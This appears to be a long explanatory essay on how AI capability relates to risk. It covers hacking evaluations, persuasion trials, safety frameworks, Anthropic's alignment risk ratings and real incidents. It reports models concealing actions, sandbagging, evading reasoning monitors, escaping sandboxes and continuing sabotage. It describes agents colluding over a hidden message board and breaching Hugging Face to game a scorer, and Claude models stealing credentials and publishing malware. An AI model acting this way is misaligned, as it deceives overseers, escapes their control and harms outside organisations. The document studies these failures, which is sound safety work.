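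AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures models' hacking ability by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which raises the implied growth over a year from about 2.8-fold to about 5.9-fold.

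Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at all six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 did so for five of them. With so few failures, the tests can no longer measure how long a task these models can complete. The trend also depends on uncertain task lengths, because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

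These horizons understate what a well-funded attacker could get from the same models. To keep results comparable over time, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In its tests on simulated networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks performance would keep improving beyond that. In an earlier experiment, AISI raised one model's score by nearly ten percentage points without changing the model, just by improving its instructions and tools.

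The simulated networks test whether a model can combine many skills into one attack. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. Ten attempts per model are too few to show which is better. The newer Mythos Preview also completed AISI's second network in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

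In both networks, the model starts with access that an attacker would normally have to gain first. The networks are also small and undefended. On a real network, security staff might notice strange activity, disconnect a machine or change stolen passwords. In these networks, the model can act conspicuously without anyone stopping it.

Even a small chance of detection adds up over a long attack. Suppose a model would finish the 32 steps 60% of the time if nobody were watching, but each step carries a 5% chance that defenders notice and stop it. The chance of getting through all 32 steps unnoticed is

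$$0.95^{32} \approx 0.19$$

The model's success rate then falls from 60% to about 12%. If the defenders noticed only 1% of steps, it would still succeed about 43% of the time. The result depends heavily on the quality of the defence, which the simulation leaves out.

When AISI reported these results, it said it was adding active defences to its tests. GPT-6 Astra later succeeded against a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, which suggests that stronger models can overcome at least some protection. The result doesn't show how often they would succeed against real companies, whose networks and staff vary far more than a simulation can.

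### Persuading people

Fraud and propaganda depend on changing what people believe or do. A model can attempt this directly in a text conversation, so a trial can test the model's own skill without a novice using it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AISI employs several of the researchers and supported the work.

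In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. The researchers assigned the persuaders at random and didn't tell people which kind they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to elite debaters, including four world champions. The best performers could win prizes of up to £1,000.

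| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their past conversations. This coaching narrowed the gap, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

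The AI's advantage over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. Without those limits, it replied almost instantly with about 294 words, whereas a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. The limits also reduced its factual claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. Its advantage therefore seems to come largely from how much information it can supply quickly.

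Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people mostly couldn't tell which persuaders were making things up. This matters for misuse because someone running a disinformation campaign has no reason to check the claims.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

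These effects faded over the following months. In a follow-up five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. A propagandist who wants lasting support might therefore need repeated conversations. Fading may matter less for fraud, since the victim may need to believe a story for only ten minutes.

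The experiments make successful fraud by AI more plausible, but they didn't measure it. The participants were volunteers paid to hold conversations that typically lasted 10 to 14 minutes. Giving pennies to a well-known charity is also much less risky than sending savings to a stranger. The human persuaders were strangers to the participants, so a friend or a trusted doctor might be more persuasive.

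AISI tested whether more capable models persuade better, which comparisons of AI with people don't show. Among open models with the same chat training, the larger ones changed people's attitudes more. But training a model specifically to persuade had a greater effect than making it larger. Smaller models with that training could rival much bigger ones, so a propagandist may not need the most capable model available.

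### Do stronger models have stronger safeguards?

AISI found only a weak relationship (R² of 0.097) between models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and how often attacks from a public competition got past the models' safeguards. The comparison tested whether more capable models understand harmful requests better and are harder to trick, which would partly offset the effect of growing capability on misuse.

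R² measures how much better a straight-line prediction does than simply guessing the average. For each model i, let yᵢ be how well it resisted attack, ȳ the average across models, and ŷᵢ the resistance that its GPQA score predicts. Then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

An R² of 1 would mean that GPQA scores predicted resistance perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were no help. An R² of 0.097 means that knowing a model's score reduces the total squared error by less than 10% and the typical error by about 5%. By comparison, the number of factual claims per conversation had an R² of 0.89 with persuasive effect across the 13 groups in Hackenburg and colleagues' first two experiments. However, averages for large groups usually fit a line better than individual cases do.

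The low R² shows that developers can't count on greater capability to strengthen safeguards. Capability could still affect safeguards, helping in some ways and hurting in others. For example, AISI notes that a more capable model can be easier to attack if the separate system monitoring it is weaker and misses what is going on.

AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them. Its best-known evidence is a comparison of two models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get past the first model's protection against biological misuse and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to get past the second's. Companies had added extra training and live monitoring between the two releases. This comparison alone can't separate the effect of effort from that of capability, because the two models may have differed in both.

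Comparisons within a single model are more convincing. AISI found that the same model's safeguards could be much easier to bypass for other harmful requests than for biological ones. General ability can't explain this difference, because the model is the same in both cases. The most likely cause is that developers have concentrated their defences on biology. Biology may also be easier to defend because, as AISI points out, developers can block requests with few legitimate uses while inconveniencing fewer honest customers. AISI didn't measure each developer's spending, so there is no R² for effort to compare with the one for capability.

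In every system, AISI found weaknesses that worked across a range of harmful requests, and the answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that a model's willingness to answer may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether the information is correct or whether a novice could use it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm, despite the models' safeguards.

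Finding a new weakness took seven hours, while finding and applying one that was already public took ten minutes. If someone published a weakness in the second model, later attackers might get past it much faster until the developer fixed it. Automation may also help attackers. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that worked against the best-defended systems.

Open-weight models need protection built in before release, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this was effective for open-weight protein models and left their other abilities largely intact, but that further training might undo the protection.

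## What developers and expert panels judge the risk to be

No experiment measures the total risk from a model, so the leading AI companies estimate it themselves before each release by combining test results with guesses about how people will use the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which abilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them.

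### From a test result to a safeguard

All three frameworks include a rule based on the claim that capability raises risk. Each company sets a capability threshold, a level of some dangerous ability such as hacking. It tests each new model against the threshold and adds stronger safeguards if the model reaches it. The rule relies on the all-else-equal reading of the claim, in which a more capable model is more dangerous if the safeguards stay the same.

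Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document published with the model, Anthropic judges that the model has reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it acknowledges some uncertainty.

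Anthropic releases the model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable, which has filters against dangerous biology and hacking requests, while only vetted customers can use Claude Mythos, which has looser filters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the November versions also share one underlying model. Because the two products have the same capability, any difference in risk has to come from the safeguards and the customers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older and weaker model answers it. Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 did. Anthropic says the protection is just as robust, which would mean that most of the requests no longer blocked are legitimate ones that the old filters stopped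 by mistake.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of capability, High and Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) applies them to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Under the 2025 version of the framework, a model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classifies GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

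Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one needs a safety case before its public launch, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the company extended this requirement to large internal deployments.

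A threshold is a commitment only if the company must make a sacrifice when it can't meet the conditions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, discusses policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that version 3 of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic now publishes regular reports in which it argues that risk is at a particular level, but they don't bind it to stop at any level.

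Thresholds also differ between companies. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post on thezvi's Substack, notes that Anthropic does not think Mythos 5.2 has reached tier 2, its higher tier for hacking, which requires a model to run whole operations autonomously, develop new offensive capabilities and persist when defenders respond. Mythos 5.2 shares a model with Fable 5.2, which outscored GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's general index. A general score doesn't establish which model is better at hacking, and neither do OpenAI's "Critical" label and Anthropic's "below tier 2" label, because they are based on different criteria.

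### Compute as a threshold

Governments have used a cruder measure. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. For a typical language model, the amount is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the line. With 17 trillion tokens it would be just over.

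The computer scientist Sara Hooker criticized compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, because smaller models often outperform larger ones and developers can improve a model after its main training. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a developer could match a model that was right at the threshold with an eighth of the compute, and the rule would not cover the new model. A fixed threshold can also cover harmless models, since it doesn't account for what they learned from their data.

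A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, when there is no model yet to test for hacking ability. That makes compute useful for deciding which models deserve a closer look, provided that regulators update the threshold and don't treat a model below it as safe.

Capability thresholds come closer to measuring risk, but they leave out propensities and most affordances. Testers can apply them before release, whereas records of harm arrive too late to prevent the first disaster. Anthropic writes a separate assessment to judge misalignment.

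### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of customers in April 2026. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes the model as the best-aligned the company has released, by a significant margin and on essentially every dimension it can measure. The report also says the model probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any Anthropic has released, and rates that risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

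Anthropic explains this by comparing Mythos Preview to a mountain guide. A seasoned guide is more careful than a novice but may still put clients in greater danger, because they hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs in more remote places. Mythos Preview was far better than its predecessors at research and engineering, and staff came to rely on it, so they gave it wider permissions and checked on it less often. When it misbehaved, its hacking skill made it better at getting around restrictions.

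In the invented example at the start, more tasks and worse incidents similarly outweigh a lower rate of misbehaviour. But while a guide's clients choose their own mountain, Anthropic chose the model's work, and could have kept it on easier tasks with closer checks. Part of the extra risk therefore came from the company's deployment decisions.

The rating covers a narrower danger than the word "risk" suggests. Anthropic asked whether the model might misuse its access inside an organisation in a way that makes a later disaster more likely. It considered six ways this could happen:

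- doing safety research badly on purpose, across many tasks
- undermining particular pieces of safety research
- hiding flaws in code for future misaligned models to exploit
- corrupting the training data of its successors
- copying itself to an outside computer and running there
- running an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company

Anthropic's assessment leaves out misuse and honest mistakes. For each of the six, Anthropic asked how likely the model was to try and how likely it was to succeed.

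### Would it try?

Anthropic found no sign that the model had a consistent hidden goal, but did find that it sometimes ignored instructions and common sense to get past technical obstacles, even if this could do damage. Usually it did so openly. Anthropic's automated monitoring found the model being dishonest about such actions, or making them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of its outputs. All the severe incidents involved earlier versions, from before some of the most effective changes to training, though staff and some outside customers had used those versions.

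That rate is less than one output in 500,000. A hundred million outputs would contain fewer than 200 detected cases. The true rate is

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{detected rate}}{\text{share of cases the monitor catches}}$$

if the monitor raises no false alarms. If the monitor caught only one case in ten, the true rate could be as high as one in 50,000. This matters more for concealment than for most behaviour, because successful concealment is what a monitor would miss.

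Outside testers found two exceptions to Mythos Preview's good record, both in early versions. When Andon Labs instructed models to maximise profit in a simulated business, Mythos Preview was much more aggressive than two earlier Claude models. Another partner gave the model AI research that an assistant had already begun to undermine in small ways. Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, to continue the sabotage. Neither test closely resembles the six dangers, and in the second the testers had written the initial sabotage themselves, but both results count against the claim that the model was better on nearly everything.

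Anthropic also checked whether training might have rewarded power-seeking, a point on which the argument about instrumental convergence lacked evidence. An early version of Mythos Preview graded each of the model's training tasks from 0 to 100 on how much it might encourage large-scale goals or a search for influence. No task scored above 18, and staff who reviewed everything above 5 found nothing concerning. This makes one route to a power-seeking model less likely, though the evidence is weaker because the grader was a version of the model under investigation.

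### Would it succeed?

Most of the six plans would require the model to keep its intentions secret. Anthropic tested this by giving models a harmful side task to complete while a monitor watched. Mythos Preview was the first Claude model to succeed undetected while writing out long reasoning, though it rarely did so. When testers told it to act only if it was confident of staying hidden, it attempted only one task in one set and succeeded about 35% of the time. The same instruction made it do worse in another set. It was also poor at keeping a password secret through a long conversation, and worse than Opus 4.6.

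A model could fail such tests on purpose. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, partly because the improvement in side-task results from one model generation to the next looked plausible. But in one transcript from a different test, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had several unfairly good answers to choose from and submitted a worse one to look less suspicious.

Anthropic also discovered that a technical error on its part had exposed the model's private reasoning to the reward signal in 8% of training episodes. The company tries not to reward or punish this reasoning, because doing so might teach a model to write reasoning that looks innocent. Anthropic says its errors in training, monitoring and security posed no significant danger at this level of capability, but that the same standard of care would be insufficient for much more capable models.

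Across the six dangers, Anthropic lists 21 reasons to expect that a plan would not happen or would not work. It rates 11 as moderate and ten as weak. Several weak protections can add up to a strong one, but only if they fail for different reasons. If three defences each stop 70% of attempts and fail independently, 2.7% of attempts get past all three. If the same attempts beat all three, 30% get through. Skill at deceiving monitors could defeat several defences at once, so greater capability may weaken the whole set faster than it weakens any single defence.

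Anthropic concludes from the case that it would probably rate the risk higher if it built a much more capable model with similar propensities, and that safety measures therefore have to improve faster than before just to keep risk low. The first version of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, added that the company had "an achievable path" to keeping risks low. Three days later, Anthropic revised the sentence to cover only the kinds of failure it had already seen in its model Mythos Preview, and promised only significant improvement.

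### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic still rated misalignment risk as very low for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. In August it raised the rating to low, where it has stayed. The table shows the ratings alongside a measure of behaviour reported by Help Net Security. Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed computing environment) on more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. The last column gives the share of scenarios in which the model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox.

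| Model | Released in 2026 | Rating of misalignment risk | Went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Very low, but higher than before | No figure |
| Mythos 5 | June | Low (August reassessment) | 39% |
| Opus 5 | July | Very low | No figure |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | Low | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | September | Low | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | Low | 3.1% |

Anthropic attributes the August change to greater uncertainty, not to a new ability, after it disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models may have been no more dangerous in August than in July, but the company had learned that it had been too confident.

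The rating then stayed the same while behaviour improved. The share of scenarios in which the model left the sandbox fell by more than 90% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, even though the newer model was more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports a rate of 3.3% and keeps the risk rating at low. A scale with so few steps could hide a real fall in risk. Anthropic may also have good reason to be cautious, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

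Greater capability can also weaken the argument for a low risk rating without changing the rating. The argument in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. According to thezvi, Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5.2 is better at acting covertly and that this weakens the first claim and two others, but says it had more evidence than it needed for its conclusion. thezvi tentatively agrees that the risk is low. The worry is that if each new model weakens the argument only a little, the company may keep repeating the conclusion after the argument no longer supports it.

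### Two models at OpenAI

OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra measures the model's dangerous capabilities, not its alignment. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate chapters for alignment, for how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning, and for dangerous capabilities, and the rating belongs to the last of these. A perfectly obedient model with Astra's hacking skill would get the same rating.

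OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with restrictions despite the rating, but dropped the planned October release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so because the model did not reliably stay within its permitted scope in internal tests. Better safeguards against hostile users would not have fixed this problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, accordingly lists sandboxes during research first, then alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model, and only then protections for public use.

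OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and thezvi quotes the company's findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI again rates the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. It is also the first model rated High for AI self-improvement that OpenAI has released outside the company. On most alignment tests it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that read its reasoning. thezvi argues that similar alignment scores are a step backwards if the tests become more misleading while the models become more powerful. The scores alone can't confirm this, but the monitoring results make them harder to rely on.

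### What would cross the line?

Deciding whether a model has reached a risk threshold takes judgment as well as test results. Anthropic had teams of experts use Mythos 5.2 on demanding scientific projects to judge whether it had reached the CB-2 threshold. In one project, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how original an idea was. Anthropic decided that the model fell short of CB-2. thezvi agrees, but complains that nobody outside the company knows which numbers would have changed that decision.

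One test in Anthropic's threshold for AI research is whether AI has doubled the company's pace of progress. In September Anthropic said it saw no sustained doubling. In November it again judged that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though thezvi cites an estimate that progress was 1.88 times as fast, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When analysts refitted the data 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or more. Evidence this uncertain doesn't let a company say confidently whether it has reached the threshold.

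The day after the release, Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold after all. The policy applies when the company either observes or expects such an acceleration, and Anthropic now expected one from future models. It had switched to the "expects" half of the rule, while the model and the data were the same. It had also revised its thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons in August. Anyone comparing ratings from different months therefore has to check that the rule stayed the same.

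The published judgements depend on different factors at different times, so the ratings can't be plotted against capability as if they were measurements of risk. OpenAI's levels depend mainly on capability. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating within the lowest band in April because of greater capability and wider use, then moved it up a band in August because of doubt about earlier evidence. It has not moved the rating back down despite a large improvement in measured propensity.

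### Judges with a stake in the answer

Developers know more than anyone about their models. They can read internal transcripts, examine the training data and see how staff use a model every day. But they also write the rules, run most of the tests and announce the results, and they lose money if they decide a model is too dangerous to sell. In that position, even an honest assessor may find it easier to accept a reassuring explanation.

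Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic published unflattering findings about Mythos Preview and limited its release, and OpenAI gave up a planned launch. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next generation of models from November 2026 to at least January 2027, and is moving dozens of staff from model development to security, monitoring and safeguards. Amodei called this a precaution and said that no incident or well-founded concern had prompted it. Such steps are more persuasive than a rating because the developer gives something up, though a reputation for caution also has commercial value. Anthropic had recently listed its shares, which rose 8% on the news.

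Outside review helps, but reviewers depend on the company for access. thezvi reports that METR questioned the method of Anthropic's risk report but still agreed that the risk was low. That agreement is some evidence that the risk is low, since METR doesn't sell the model. But Anthropic attaches no probability to "low" or "very low", so it is unclear what level of risk METR agreed to, or whether the August change meant twice the risk or a hundred times. Redwood Research's guesses may be wrong, but they are numerical, so other researchers can dispute them.

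### A panel of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed a much wider group for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 participants came from universities, companies, governments and civil society in 37 countries. Each needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 participants completed all of them.

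The panel rated the 24 risk subdomains of the MIT repository. For each risk within their expertise, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this once for a business-as-usual scenario with no new measures against AI risk, and once for a scenario in which governments and organisations made pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce it.

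| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | 3.44 or less | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

False information was also among the five most severe risks, with a mean of 3.44, but its chance of catastrophe was only 12.8%. The mean hides such differences because it treats the levels as equal steps:

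$$\text{mean severity} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k$$

where pₖ is the probability of level k. Moving from negligible to minor harm adds as much as moving from severe to catastrophic. Anyone mainly worried about disasters should look at the third column, where misalignment comes close to the top. Even there the order is uncertain. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4% and overlaps with all the others for which the table gives a decimal.

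The panel ranked misuse slightly above misalignment. The comparison is less clear because the top category, dangerous capabilities, overlaps with both. For example, an AI-designed pathogen would fit under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. When every expert could name three top concerns from the whole list, weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, and dangerous capabilities tied for fourth, with 21.6%.

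In this study, an outcome is catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. That is a lower threshold than in the AI Safety Atlas, where the word refers to harm to about a tenth of humanity, and it helps explain why experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

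If each of those 18 risks has at least a 10% chance of producing a catastrophic outcome by 2030, the expected number of such outcomes is at least 1.8, whether or not the risks are linked. This doesn't mean that one is nearly certain, because a single disaster could count under several headings, and if the risks tend to occur together, the most likely number could still be zero. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one would occur.

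When experts assumed mitigation, their estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell by about two-fifths to three-fifths for the risks in the table. They still gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Experts therefore thought that ordinary measures would help a great deal but not be enough, which contradicts the idea that capability alone determines the level of risk. But the mitigation scenario didn't specify any measures, so each expert may have imagined a different policy. The risks with the highest ratings also had the most room to fall.

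The panel had less to gain from a reassuring answer than a developer does, but it had its own biases. Some participants nominated themselves, and volunteers for a study of AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. Participants rated only their own specialities, which they may consider especially important. Saeri and colleagues point out that they chose specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts, and that specialists often rate extreme outcomes as more likely than the best forecasters do. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence over the results.

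Revising answers over three rounds can clear up misunderstandings, but it can't supply evidence that nobody has. The panel finished before the April 2026 jump in hacking ability and the incidents that followed, and it never had to compare a weaker model with a stronger one. Its estimates show which dangers specialists fear and how much they hope to prevent, but not how much of that fear is about capability itself.

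## Incidents outside the laboratory

Real break-ins by AI systems can show whether the factors that create risk have ever combined to harm someone, which tests and expert estimates can't. By late 2026, several had been well documented. All of them involved computer security, where attacks leave detailed logs, so they are better evidence about hacking than about biology or fraud.

### An espionage campaign

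Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. The attackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets a model write and run software. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), they targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and Claude Code did 80–90% of the work. Anthropic attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

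This was misuse because the willingness came from people. The model supplied much of the ability, and Anthropic says its tests had shown hacking ability doubling in six months. The main affordance was a tool that could act on computers as well as give advice. The attackers got past the safeguards at first by manipulating the model into cooperating, but monitoring later exposed them. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic then banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and added new detectors. Anthropic could not have done this if the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines.

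The 80–90% figure measures how much of the work the attackers automated, not how much harm the model added. If it refers to human labour, the same staff could attack five to ten times as many targets. But a state can hire more hackers, so the model may add less risk than that increase suggests. Nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the model.

There is much less information about a second misuse case, which Casper mentioned in his interview with the Harvard Gazette. It was an attack in India in which people consulted AI models about making harmful chemicals such as ricin. This is some evidence that terrorists will try to use AI. The case doesn't show uplift, because Casper didn't say which models they used, what answers they got, or whether a web search would have served them as well.

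### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the intrusion.

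OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It had switched off the filters it uses in its products so the results would show the models' full ability. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet, but some got onto the internet, picked up login details that people had left exposed there, and used them to enter Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they took control of parts of its systems and copied some private data and code.

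OpenAI let outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks, though OpenAI hadn't intended this. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

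The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. They had already worked out answers that would have earned full marks, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got those answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack was unnecessary even to cheat. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

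In their written reasoning, agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some raised ethical doubts. One declined to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real person for access to data. But such doubts rarely changed what the agents did, and one agent justified continuing by writing "task impossible, peers doing it". METR searched its roughly 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human.

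All four factors contributed:

- **Capability.** The agents found flaws that nobody had known about. Weaker agents with the same habits would probably have stayed inside the test environment.
- **Propensity.** OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and that agents' attempts to probe systems outside their task became more common during one of the training runs.
- **Affordances.** Thousands of agents ran in parallel with access to a shared service, and some could work for days. The longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to join the message board.
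- **Safeguards.** The product filters were off, the network controls failed, and staff didn't stop the tests when they saw the first warning signs.

An internal research model made up about 95% of the attacking agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol made up the rest. The two models are similar in scale, but OpenAI had trained the research model to be especially persistent and to work with other agents. This suggests that training made a large difference at roughly equal capability, although the 95% figure doesn't show how likely each model was to attack. If the research model also made up 95% of the agents running the test, the two models were equally likely to join the attack.

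Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, but they advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They fixed the problem and resumed testing two days later, and the new tests led to the Hugging Face breach.

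In preliminary experiments OpenAI has since run, the instructions and software it uses for customers reduced the models' propensity to compromise infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. But OpenAI designed these experiments after the attack, so they may not predict how well the same setup would prevent a different kind of failure.

METR's account has limits too. Its team had six days on site and couldn't run the main model. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the transcripts, and warns that Sol often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reviewing. The account may therefore be too charitable to those agents.

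Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that, as the investigation continued, OpenAI updated its public account to report limited use of four accounts on other services. OpenAI also clarified that GPT-6 Astra was not involved, and that incidents involving AISI and the testing company Irregular were separate.

### Three breaches at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest took place in April.

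Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment. The models mistook real companies they came across for part of the exercise.

| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data | Recognised that the system was real and carried on |
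| Mythos 5, in one run | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems | Considered the possibility, then decided it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model, in one run | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

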